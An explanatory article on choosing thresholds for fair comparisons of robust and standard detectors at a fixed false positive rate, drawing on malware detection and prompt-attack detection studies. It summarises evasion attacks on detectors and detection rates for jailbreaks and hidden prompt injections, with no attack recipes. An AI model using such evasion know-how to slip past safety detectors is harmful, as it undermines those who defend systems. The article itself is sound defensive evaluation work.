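# Setting thresholds for a fair comparison of robust and standard classifiers at a fixed false positive rate

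## Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of robustness

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. People usually call it a detector when one class is something to catch, such as malware, spam or a prompt written to break a chatbot's safety rules. The class to catch is the positive class, and everything else is benign. Most current detectors are machine-learning models that give each input a score, which tends to be higher the more the input resembles the positive class. The detector flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold and lets the rest pass.

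Attackers try to make their inputs score below a classifier's threshold. Researchers have developed robust models, which are meant to be harder to fool, and compare them with standard models to measure the added protection. The result depends heavily on each model's threshold, which controls two error rates.

### Two error rates

*Bytes to Threats*, a 2026 paper on a malware detector called MalwareFormer, gives a full set of counts for one threshold. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) tested the detector on 30,233 files:

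| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 16,966 | 245 | 17,211 |
| Benign | 253 | 12,769 | 13,022 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 16,966 of 17,211, or 98.6%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 253 of 13,022, or 1.94%. Each rate uses only its own row of the table, so neither depends on how much malware the test set contains.

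The pair of rates at one threshold is called an operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. This area can mislead because a detector in service runs at only one point on its curve. AvastNet, a competing detector, had a slightly larger area than MalwareFormer (99.68% against 99.61%), but at the thresholds used it missed 46 more malicious files and raised 67 more false alarms.

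Developers normally split their data in three. They fit the model on the training set, make their remaining choices, including the threshold, on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a review of how security researchers use machine learning, advises setting the test data aside early and storing it separately until the end. A threshold chosen on one set of files won't behave identically on another, so the target false positive rate (FPR), which the developer aimed for, can differ from the realised FPR, which the threshold gives on new data.

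### Why the false positive rate has to be low

Benign files are far more common than malicious ones, so even an FPR of 1.94% can produce many false alarms. Li, Roundy and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied program files from 100 million computers. Among files that appeared on only one machine, which made up 94% of the total, they found 80 benign files for every malicious one. Later work sometimes applies this ratio to files on a network in general, which is broader than what they measured, but the ratio is good enough for an example.

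Suppose a detector scans 100 malicious files and 8,000 benign ones, and catches 90 of the malicious files. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 80 benign files, so 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are false. At an FPR of 0.1%, it flags 8 benign files, and 8% of its alarms are false. The 8% is a slight underestimate, because reaching the lower FPR means raising the threshold, which probably loses some detections. If the TPR dropped to 70%, 8 of 78 alarms, or about 10%, would be false.

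MalwareFormer's test had more malware than benign files, and only 1.5% of its alarms were false. If both error rates stayed the same but there were 80 benign files for each malicious one, about 61% of its alarms would be false.

Axelsson (1999) discussed this problem early on, for intrusion detection, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a hypothetical small computer site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every trace would need an FPR of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less, since at an FPR of 0.001%, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected a security officer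 facing mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all.

*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual maximum false positive rate (FPR) for malware detection in production at 0.1%, with 0.001% or less preferred. But the tolerable rate depends on how many inputs the detector checks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages with two kinds of user. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a 0.1% FPR produced 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 true detections a day. For a single company, which had far fewer packages to check, a 10% FPR produced 1.24 false alarms a day.

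In the company's case, the realised FPR also differed from the target. None of the packages it used came under attack during the trial, so every alert was false, and the reported accuracy of 97.12% implies a realised FPR of 2.88%. The threshold came from a different dataset, where it had given an FPR of 10%, so the error was in the company's favour.

### Evasion attacks and what the attacker wants

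In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The altered input must still be useful to the attacker. For example, malware must still run, and a spam email must still carry its advertisement.

Even crude changes to a detector's input can lower its TPR. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tested several detectors, each with its threshold set at 1% FPR, by adding benign material to the file descriptions that the model takes as input. When this padding made up 25% of the description, one detector's TPR on 111 malicious files fell from 88.29% (98 files) to 50.45% (56 files). The padding barely changed the model's individual answers about each file, but small shifts across many answers together moved scores across the threshold.

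Two metrics can express such a result. TPR under attack is the share of all positives that the detector still flags after the attack, here 50%. Attack success rate is the share of originally detected positives that evade detection after the attack. If the 56 files still flagged were all among the 98 originally detected, then 42 of the 98 evaded detection, or 43%.

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a description of what changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. The two differ greatly in practice. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran one of each on the same family of malware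 detectors. The white-box attack, PGD, makes many tiny changes to the numbers that represent a file, without producing a working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the actual program without changing what it does.

Calling a classifier "robust" means very little without specifying the threat model. PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise evaded it 13% of the time. Training against PGD reduced PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% but did not reliably protect against MalGuise. Training against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time.

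Attackers normally want a detector to make only one of its two possible errors, which is to classify a positive as benign. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, give the example of a spammer, who tries to get spam classified as ordinary mail and never the reverse. They see the same pattern in malware, insurance claims and financial fraud. NIST describes one exception, in which an attacker added emails full of ordinary words to a spam filter's training data so that the filter would block legitimate mail. But that attack corrupts the training, and evasion of a trained detector is nearly always one-sided. A comparison therefore measures robustness on the positives and uses unaltered benign inputs to measure the FPR.

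### Robustness that survived attacks and robustness with a proof

A standard model is trained for accuracy on ordinary data, with no special defence. A robust model is built to keep its decisions the same when an attacker alters its inputs in the ways a given threat model allows. The most common way to build one is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked inputs during training and teach the model their correct labels.

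Evidence for robustness comes in two kinds. The first is empirical: researchers attack the model and measure how well it holds up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. For example, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, report that researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 months before the conference took place, and another thirteen not long after.

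The second kind is certified robustness, where a proof guarantees that the decision on a given input stays the same under every change up to a certain size, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. That size is the input's certified radius. For a detector, the useful summary is the certified TPR at radius r, which is the share of positives that the detector flags and provably keeps flagging under any change up to size r. The guarantee covers only the type of change that the proof measures, and only up to the radius. Most methods are also conservative, so an input with no certificate may still be safe.

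Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get certificates for large models. It makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs an ordinary classifier, the base model, on all of them and takes a vote. For images, the alteration is random noise. Huang and colleagues work with program files and delete bytes at random, as many as 99.5% of them in one setting. With so much random alteration, a small change by an attacker can move the vote only a little, so a lopsided vote cannot flip until the change reaches a size that can be calculated. Because the vote uses a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%. A smoothed detector also has two thresholds instead of the usual one. The base threshold is the score at which the base model flags a single copy, and the vote threshold is the share of copies it must flag before the detector flags the input.

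In that 99.5% setting, half of the files in one test set had a certified radius of at least about 137 bytes. This is only 0.06% of a file at the median, but it isn't negligible, because when the same researchers ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

### What robustness costs

Robust models usually do worse on ordinary inputs. The broadest comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), compares the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard with that of standard models, using only unaltered images. Across four benchmarks, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models of the same or a similar architecture. About half of the matches were approximate, but the range was still 4 to 14 points with exact matches only, so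 poor matching doesn't explain the loss.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the amount of random alteration. When Cohen and colleagues quadrupled the noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their smoothed classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%, but the researchers could certify larger radii. The losses were smaller for malware. With 99.5% deletion, Huang and colleagues' smoothed model had 96.5% accuracy, against 98.9% for the unsmoothed model. On a second, apparently harder dataset, deleting 97% of bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1%.

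An image classifier that picks the most likely of many classes has no detection threshold, so any loss in performance shows up as lower accuracy. With a detector, the operator can choose what form the loss takes. A high threshold limits false alarms but lets more malware through. A low threshold keeps the TPR up but produces more false alarms, and it also makes any detector harder to evade, robust or not. In the extreme case, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, a classifier that flags everything has an infinite certified radius on the positive class.

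Li, Akil and Bertino set every detector to the same target FPR, at 0.5%, 1% and 2% in turn. The defences then lowered the TPR on unaltered malware by very different amounts. Training against small PGD changes lowered it by at most 8%, and training against larger ones by 10–16%. One version of the MalGuise training lowered it by no more than 4%, while another, which also used attacked copies of older malware, lowered it by 32–44%.

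*EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, describes setting the threshold at 1% FPR as the general practice and as fair with regard to false alarms. Other researchers have held other quantities equal when comparing robust and standard models, and this choice can change how the models rank.

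## Choosing what to hold equal

### How a lower threshold imitates robustness

Suppose a detector's scores for benign files follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for malware have mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. An attacker can alter any malicious file so that its score drops by 1. The same detector then gives these results at three thresholds:

| FPR | Threshold | TPR | TPR under attack | Attack success rate |
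|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 28% | 6% | 80% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 57% | 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 80% | 44% | 45% |

The same detector looks much more robust at a 5% FPR than at 0.1%, even though the attack lowers every score by as much as before. The improvement comes entirely from accepting 50 times as many false alarms. If a researcher tested a robust model at 5% and a standard one at 0.1%, the robust model would look more robust even if its training had no effect.

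*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. One of its detectors, Nebula, judges programs by how they behave in an emulator. The researchers tested it on 388 malicious files that an attack had altered to fool a different detector. Nebula flagged 45% of them at its original threshold and 55% at a lower one. The paper describes this as improved robustness, although the researchers hadn't retrained the model. Lowering the threshold also raised Nebula's detection rate on the same files before the attack, from 47% to 55%.

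Certificates have the same weakness, and for one type of model the effect is easy to calculate. Pfrommer and colleagues built classifiers whose score is a convex function, meaning that it never falls below any of its tangent planes. A flat plane can only drop so far over a given distance, which limits how much an attacker can lower the score. Their classifier flags an input when its score g plus an adjustable offset τ is above zero, so raising τ has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Their formula for the certified radius leaves out τ for simplicity. With τ put back in, it is

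r = (g + τ) / L,

where L measures how steep the score is at that input. L doesn't depend on τ, so raising τ by 1 adds 1/L to the certified radius of every input that the classifier already flags. Raising it without limit leads to the extreme case mentioned earlier, the classifier that flags everything and has an infinite certified radius.

A comparison therefore has to hold something equal on the benign side, or at least put a price on it.

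### The default threshold

The easiest choice is to leave each model at its default threshold, often 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. This needs no extra data, and it's a reasonable test of a product that customers will run as delivered. But a score of 0.5 can mean very different things in different models. Li and colleagues, who trained malware detectors against PGD and MalGuise, note that each defence leads to a different threshold for the same FPR. A shared threshold therefore gives the models different FPRs.

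Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives an example from the detection of malicious prompts. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin tested it on each of 17 datasets after training it on the others. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. One of the probe's competitors was PromptGuard 2, a classifier that reads only the text. At a threshold of 0.5 the probe had an FPR of 6.8%, against 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. Raising the probe's threshold until its FPR was also 0.4% changed the results completely:

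| TPR by attack type | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% FPR | Probe, 6.8% FPR | Probe, 0.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other data | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
| Openly harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |

The probe leads on three of the four attack types at its default threshold but on only one at the matched FPR. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that probes beat PromptGuard 2 on hidden instructions at a matched FPR.

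### Equal false positive rates

The main argument for equal FPRs is that a false alarm burdens the operator about equally whichever model raises it. The FPR also depends only on benign inputs, which evasion attacks don't alter, so it stays the same while researchers try different attacks on the positives. For example, *One Detector Fits All* measured TPR at 1% FPR on both ordinary and disguised malicious packages. The best existing detector's TPR fell from 95% on the ordinary packages to 24% on the disguised ones, and none of that drop can be due to a change in false alarms.

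Even when two models are compared at the same FPR, the choice of FPR can determine which one performs better. Model A is the detector in the first example. Model B gives benign files the same scores as Model A, but its malware scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 48% |
| 1% | 57% | 63% |
| 2.3% | 69% | 69% |
| 5% | 80% | 75% |

B's scores for malware are more spread out. It gives more malware files very high scores, so it catches more at a strict threshold, but it also gives more of them low scores, so it misses more at a lenient one. Researchers could truthfully report either model as better, depending on the FPR they chose. They can guard against this by picking the FPR before seeing any results, based on how many false alarms the intended user can handle, and by reporting several FPRs if there are several kinds of user.

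An attack can also move the point where the curves cross. If it lowers both models' malware scores by 1, B beats A at every FPR below about 16%. At a 5% FPR, A detects more of the unaltered malware (80% against 75%), but B detects more of the attacked malware (57% against 44%). Which model is better depends on how much of the malware attackers will alter, so the comparison needs detection rates for both kinds.

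Attack success rates can be misleading even at equal FPRs, because they count only the positives that a model detected before the attack. Suppose that one model detects 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack hides 30 of those 90, while another detects 50 and the attack hides 10 of them. The first model still flags 60 files after the attack and the second flags only 40, but the second looks more robust because its attack success rate is 20%, compared with 33% for the first.

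Li and colleagues deal with this by attacking only the files that every model detects at the chosen FPR. Every model is then tested on the same malware, but the model with the lowest TPR largely determines which files are left, and these tend to be the easy ones. TPR under attack avoids this problem because it is measured on all the malware. However, it doesn't separate malware missed because of the attack from malware the model would have missed anyway, so it's best to report it beside the TPR on unaltered malware.

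### Equal accuracy on both classes

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the most complete way to present a certified detector. For every radius r and offset τ, they calculate the share of positives that the classifier flags and provably keeps flagging within that radius. They plot these shares as a surface, and its edge at r = 0 gives the ordinary TPR. They call the surface an analogue of the ROC curve for robustness in one direction. Instead of τ, one axis shows the accuracy on positives minus the accuracy on negatives, which they find more informative.

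Cutting through the surface at a fixed FPR gives a curve of certified TPR against radius, which is what an operator with a limit on false alarms needs. Their comparisons instead cut it at the threshold where a classifier is equally accurate on both classes, meaning TPR equals 1 − FPR.

One of their two reasons for comparing this way is computing time. Their classifier certifies a malware file in about 0.003 seconds, and extra thresholds add almost no time because g and L in the formula above stay the same. The randomized smoothing methods they tested needed around 112 to 115 seconds per file, and they consider computing the full surface infeasible for conventional methods. This seems too pessimistic for smoothing, because a researcher can save the base model's score for every altered copy and then apply any number of base thresholds without running the model again.

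Their other reason is that balancing lets readers compare the certified curves directly, without considering accuracy on the other class. This holds only if all the methods reach the same balanced accuracy. Model A above balances at 89% and Model B at 84%, so their FPRs are 10.6% and 15.9%. B has more false alarms because it separates the classes less well at that point, and the extra false alarms make it harder to evade. A balanced comparison can likewise give a poor certified classifier larger radii. The researchers report each method's accuracy without attacks, so readers can look for this.

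An appendix explains how the researchers found the thresholds. For models with a score they could adjust directly, they computed the ROC curve and took the threshold where the difference between TPR and 1 − FPR was smallest. For smoothed classifiers, the base threshold affects the final vote only indirectly, so they used a binary search. They ran the smoothed classifier on the test set, compared its accuracy on the two classes, moved the base threshold to narrow the gap, and repeated this until the gap was below 1%. The same procedure would work for a target FPR, but the researchers would need separate data for the search.

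The comparison gives almost no information about performance at low FPRs. Even a balanced accuracy of 99% means an FPR of 1%, ten times the usual maximum for malware detection in production. The FPR is far higher on harder tasks. In a side experiment on telling cats from dogs, a stripped-down version of the classifier had balanced accuracies of 57.3% and 63.9%, depending on which animal was the protected class, so the FPRs were about 43% and 36%. Since ROC curves can cross, a ranking at such rates may not hold at 0.1%.

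Their malware experiment doesn't measure false alarms on benign software, since licensing makes clean programs hard to share. The task was to distinguish the malware family Allaple.A from a mixture of 24 others, with certificates for the mixture. Their classifier's certified radii were about a hundred times those of the smoothing methods, but this experiment can't show how much of that advantage would remain at a low FPR on ordinary programs.

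### Equal clean accuracy

Researchers who certify image classifiers have usually compared methods at the same noise level. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, propose comparing them at the same clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. They adjust the noise in training and certification until each method reaches a specified clean accuracy, then compare average certified radii. The average covers all test images and counts a misclassified image as zero. This measure has other faults, but methods can be matched on clean accuracy without using it.

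Their clearest example compares Gaussian and uniform random noise. They measured the size of an attack by adding up the changes to all the pixels, and uniform noise is best for that measure according to earlier theory.

| Noise | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

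At equal noise, Gaussian smoothing has the larger radius and uniform smoothing has the better accuracy, so neither clearly wins. At nearly equal accuracy, uniform smoothing has more than twice the radius of Gaussian smoothing, as the theory predicts. Equal noise is a poor basis for comparison because uniform noise evidently reduces accuracy less than the same amount of Gaussian noise.

Nandi and colleagues then compared their training method with two others at seven levels of clean accuracy, from about 45% to 75%. Their method had the largest radius at every level when they averaged over two ways of measuring an attack's size. With straight-line distance alone, it was nearly tied with the better of the other two at several levels, and slightly behind at about 70% (0.637 against 0.648). They could have missed this if they had compared the methods at only one accuracy level.

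Holding overall accuracy equal is probably the best choice available for an image classifier with many classes and no positive class. It works much less well for a detector, because overall accuracy mixes the two kinds of error. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a detector with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 6% is 96% accurate, but so is one with a TPR of 92.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, which raises a sixtieth as many false alarms. The weight of each kind of error also depends on the ratio of benign to malicious files in the test set. With 80 benign files for every malicious one, a detector that never flags anything is 98.8% accurate.

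### Whole curves, parts of curves and costs

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by comparing whole ROC curves, usually by the area under each curve. This helps show whether a model has learned to separate the classes at all, but most of the area lies at FPRs that no operator would accept. Model A has an area of 96% and Model B has 91%, yet B is better at every FPR below 2.3%.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of prompt-attack detectors using both metrics that cover all thresholds and metrics at low FPRs. They found a gap between how well detectors ranked prompts and how useful they would be in deployment. Results were sensitive to the threshold, and no detector was best in every setting. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies remained competitive on a test whose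 benign prompts contained attack-like wording.

A compromise is to average the TPR over only the relevant part of the curve. For FPRs from 0 to 1%, the average is about 44% for Model A and 57% for Model B, which correctly favors Model B for an operator who needs an FPR somewhere in that range. The average is also less sensitive than a single point to the researcher's exact choice of threshold. However, operators run a detector at one threshold, not an average of several, and the researcher still has to choose the upper limit of the range.

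Cost weighting replaces the fixed FPR with a price for each error. The researcher estimates how common malware is and how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed malicious file, then gives each model the threshold that minimizes its own total cost. With 80 benign files per malicious one, the cost per malicious file, counted in false alarms, is

80 × FPR + k × (1 − TPR),

where k is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If k is 100, Model A costs 18.9 at its best threshold and Model B 27.5. If k is 10, A costs 4.9 and B costs 4.5, so B wins narrowly.

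In principle this is the most sensible basis for a purchase. It lets the models have different FPRs when the extra false alarms are worth it, and the formula can use TPR under attack for the share of malware that attackers will have altered. But few operators know k even to within a factor of ten, and which model is better here changes within that range. A limit on false alarms is much easier to state, since an operator usually knows how many alerts the staff can check in a day. For most published comparisons, an equal, low FPR is the better default, with costs as a supplement when someone can estimate them.

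### Detectors with no threshold to adjust

Some detectors give only a verdict. A common example is a language model acting as a judge, which reads a prompt and answers that it is safe or unsafe. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B this way with four different sets of instructions. On a mixture of benign prompts and attacks hidden in other data, they gave four separate operating points:

| Instructions to the judge | TPR | FPR |
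|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentioning hidden attacks by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| With three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Telling the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Rewriting a judge's instructions can raise its TPR while lowering its FPR, which moving a threshold cannot do. Mentioning hidden attacks by name had this effect. Researchers also have no reliable way to write instructions that give a judge an FPR of exactly 1%.

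The solution is to adjust the threshold of the model that has one until its FPR matches the fixed system's. The probe had an FPR of 3.4% on these prompts, close to the 3.5% of the judge with worked examples, and it detected 68.2% of the attacks against the judge's 46.0%. When there are several fixed systems, the adjustable model's threshold has to be reset to match each one. On the full benchmark, Fomin set the probe's FPR to 3.0% to compare it with LlamaGuard, a safety model from Meta, and to 4.4% to compare it with the judge with basic instructions. At 3.0%, the probe detected 55.6% of jailbreaks against LlamaGuard's 28.9%, but only 63.9% of openly harmful requests against LlamaGuard's 97.4%. At 4.4%, it led the judge on jailbreaks by less than three percentage points.

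Two fixed systems with different FPRs are harder to compare. If one has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR, it is better. Otherwise, the only way to match their FPRs is to ignore some of one system's alarms at random. To lower the security-analyst judge's FPR from 18.9% to 3.5%, an operator would have to ignore more than four in five of its alarms, and its TPR would fall from 93% to about 17%. The judge with worked examples is clearly better at that FPR, which isn't obvious from the original numbers.

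It's worth checking whether a system can provide a score before treating it as fixed. PromptGuard 2 is an ordinary classifier, so a researcher could move its threshold too and compare it with the probe across a range of FPRs. Even the judge ran on a model with downloadable weights, so its probability for the answer "unsafe" could probably have served as a score.

### When one system sets the rate for all

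Setting every other system's threshold to match one system's FPR is fair in the narrow sense that they all have the same allowance for false alarms, but it also lets that system's designers choose the FPR for the comparison. One example is SLIFER, the malware detector in Ponte and colleagues' paper, which passes each file through four stages: a set of hand-written signatures, a neural network that reads raw bytes, a decision-tree model called GBDT-EMBER, and Nebula. The file counts as malware as soon as any stage flags it, so false alarms accumulate across the stages.

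At first the researchers kept the stages at their original thresholds. On the larger of two datasets, the full SLIFER pipeline detected 89% of the malware and GBDT-EMBER alone detected 75%. They concluded that SLIFER outperformed the single models, but its FPR was 6.4%, against 0.28% for GBDT-EMBER, so it raised about 23 times as many false alarms.

They then tuned the pipeline by trying combinations of thresholds for its three machine-learning stages and keeping the one with the best F1 score, a kind of average of the TPR and the share of alarms that are real. This gave an FPR of 6.7% on the validation data, and they set the single models to the same target. On the test files from the larger dataset, GBDT-EMBER now detected 95% and SLIFER 92%, so SLIFER no longer had its 14-point lead. The realised FPRs were 7.1% for GBDT-EMBER and 6.1% for SLIFER, so the three-point gap is only weak evidence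 that GBDT-EMBER is better.

The 6.7% FPR came from the F1 score and the mix of files. The two datasets together had about 1.7 malicious files for every benign one, so false alarms lowered the score only slightly. If there were 80 benign files for each malicious one, as in the earlier example, about 85% of SLIFER's alarms would be false at this setting. An operator would want to know how the systems compare at an FPR of 0.1%, but SLIFER can't go that low without changes to its signatures. They have no threshold, and by themselves they flagged about 0.9% of the benign files in the larger dataset. Adjusting the other stages can't bring the pipeline's FPR below that.

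The alternative is to choose a target FPR independently of the systems and tune each one to meet it. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) does this for 37 multi-stage malware detectors, tuning each to an FPR of about 1% before attacking it under four threat models. One family of designs was the most robust, or tied for most robust, under almost all the threat models. The researchers attribute this partly to more training data for each stage and partly to the lack of an extra filtering threshold, which gave attackers another way through the other families. Since all the systems had roughly the same FPR, a more lenient overall setting is unlikely to explain the difference.

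## Setting the threshold on validation data or on test data

Researchers need benign inputs to set each model's threshold at the target FPR. Some use the validation set and others use the test set. Papers may describe either result as "TPR at 1% FPR", but the two results measure different things.

### The two procedures

To set a threshold on validation data, a researcher does what an operator would have to do:

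1. Train the model, then stop changing it.
2. Score the benign validation inputs and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply the number of benign inputs by the target FPR and round down. This is the number of false alarms to allow, and the next score on the list becomes the threshold.
4. Apply the threshold to the test set and count the flagged inputs in each class.

Huang and colleagues, for example, had 7,012 benign files in one validation set. A target FPR of 0.5% allows 35 false alarms among them, so the threshold is the 36th-highest score. Applying this threshold to the test set gives the realised FPR and TPR, which are the rates a user would have got by setting the threshold in advance.

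To set a threshold on test data, the researcher sorts the benign test scores, picks the threshold that flags the target share of them, and counts the positives above it. This is the same as drawing the test ROC curve and reading off the TPR at the target FPR. Apart from rounding and tied scores, this method gives every model the target FPR on the test set, so the experiment can't show whether a threshold chosen without the test data would have hit the target. With a 1% target, it measures the share of malware that scores higher than 99% of these benign files.

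It also matters whether the TPR comes from validation or test data. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) is about catching intruders who search a company's directory of users and computers. The researchers chose the threshold that had the highest TPR on validation data while averaging less than one false alarm per customer per day. The 57% TPR they give for one such threshold is a point on the validation ROC curve, so it doesn't show how the threshold performed on new data.

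### The objection from malware research

Nguyen and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first in malware detection to object to setting thresholds on test data. Most of the earlier work they reviewed had target FPRs between 0.1% and 0.00002%. Some of it had evaluated models on their training data, and the rest had taken the threshold from the test set. They objected that nobody has the test set when choosing a threshold, so users can't count on a TPR that depends on already knowing the right one.

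The researchers measured how much this choice matters on the two largest public collections. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious, and all the test files appeared after the training files. It has no validation set, so they made one from the training data by cross-validation. SOREL-20M, from the security company Sophos, has about 2.5 million validation files and 4.2 million test files, 2.8 million of them benign.

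For three combinations of model and dataset, they compared the two procedures' TPRs at each FPR. The relative difference exceeded 30% in places and generally grew as the FPR fell. Part of the difference is sampling error, since few benign files determine the threshold for a very low FPR. The differences were smallest for a neural network on the Sophos data, which the researchers attribute partly to the size of the dataset.

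These differences are absolute values, so they don't show which procedure gave the higher TPR. The detailed results for validation thresholds on the Sophos data are more informative. The LightGBM model combines many decision trees.

| Model | Target FPR | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1% | 1.18% | 80.6% |
| LightGBM | 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% |
| LightGBM | 0.01% | 0.004% | 23.0% |
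| Neural network | 1% | 0.87% | 97.8% |
| Neural network | 0.1% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| Neural network | 0.01% | 0.009% | 90.2% |

The researchers aimed for 90% of each target false positive rate to leave a margin. For the 0.1% target, they aimed for 0.09%, but LightGBM's actual rate was about 0.15%.

A threshold set on test data at exactly 0.1% FPR would have given LightGBM a TPR of at most 52.6%, because the TPR can't rise when the FPR falls. The reported result would have left out the extra false alarms but wouldn't have exaggerated the TPR. At the 0.01% target, the realised FPR was instead less than half the target, so a test threshold would have given a TPR of at least 23.0%, and probably more than a user would have got.

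Nguyen and colleagues call the test-set figure overfit. That seems too strong, because the procedure fixes the FPR and the TPR is whatever results, with no search for the threshold that gives the best TPR. The figure can still be a poor forecast, but it isn't necessarily biased upwards.

### Penalising an overshoot

A validation threshold gives two numbers per model, which makes models harder to rank. Nguyen and colleagues combine them into one score:

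C = TPR − max(FPR − T, 0) / T,

where FPR is the realised rate and T is the target. A model that stays within the target scores its TPR. A model that exceeds the target loses the excess, measured as a fraction of the target. Suppose a model has a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the excess is a tenth of the target and C is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the excess is ten times the target and C is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

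At the 0.1% target on the Sophos data, the neural network had a C of 0.94 and LightGBM had a C of 0.03. The researchers then adjusted each file's score according to the model's uncertainty about it before setting the threshold. One version lowered LightGBM's realised FPR to 0.097% and raised its C to 0.53. The TPR rose by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the improvement in C came from removing the penalty.

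The size of the penalty is arbitrary. A detector that catches all malware but has twice the target FPR scores zero, the same as one that flags nothing. The penalty led to an odd result on EMBER2018 with a logistic regression model and a target of 0.01%. With the ordinary threshold, the model flagged nothing, and its score of zero was the best of four versions. The other three exceeded the target and scored as low as −7.6. Nguyen and colleagues argue that those three were still preferable, since flagging nothing is like having no antivirus software. But two of the three were worse than having no antivirus software, because they flagged a larger share of the benign files than of the malware.

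The combined score can also reverse a ranking. On EMBER2018 with a 0.1% target, the results were:

| Model | Realised FPR | TPR | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.155% | 69.5% | 0.15 |
| Bayesian MalConv | 0.081% | 50.0% | 0.50 |

Bayesian MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. It has a much better combined score than LightGBM at the 0.1% target, but LightGBM separates the classes better at low FPRs. At the stricter 0.01% target, both models had a realised FPR of 0.008%, and LightGBM detected 48.9% of the malware while Bayesian MalConv detected 24.2%. LightGBM's low score at the 0.1% target reflects a badly placed threshold. An operator needs to know about that, but moving the threshold would fix it without changing the model. It's best to publish the realised FPR and TPR beside any combined score, so that readers can tell a bad threshold from a bad model.

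### Test thresholds after 2021

Researchers still set thresholds on test data. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports TPR at 1% FPR "on the test sets", which most naturally means that a separate threshold was set on each test set.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a more prominent case. It presents a successor to the EMBER2018 dataset, with 3.2 million files in six formats, and reports a TPR of 94.48% at 1% FPR for a LightGBM detector. Joyce and colleagues almost certainly read this figure off the test set's ROC curve, since it appears with that curve, they describe no other way of setting the threshold, and the dataset has only a training set covering 52 weeks and a test set covering the next 12. Edward Raff and James Holt, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 2021 objection with Nguyen.

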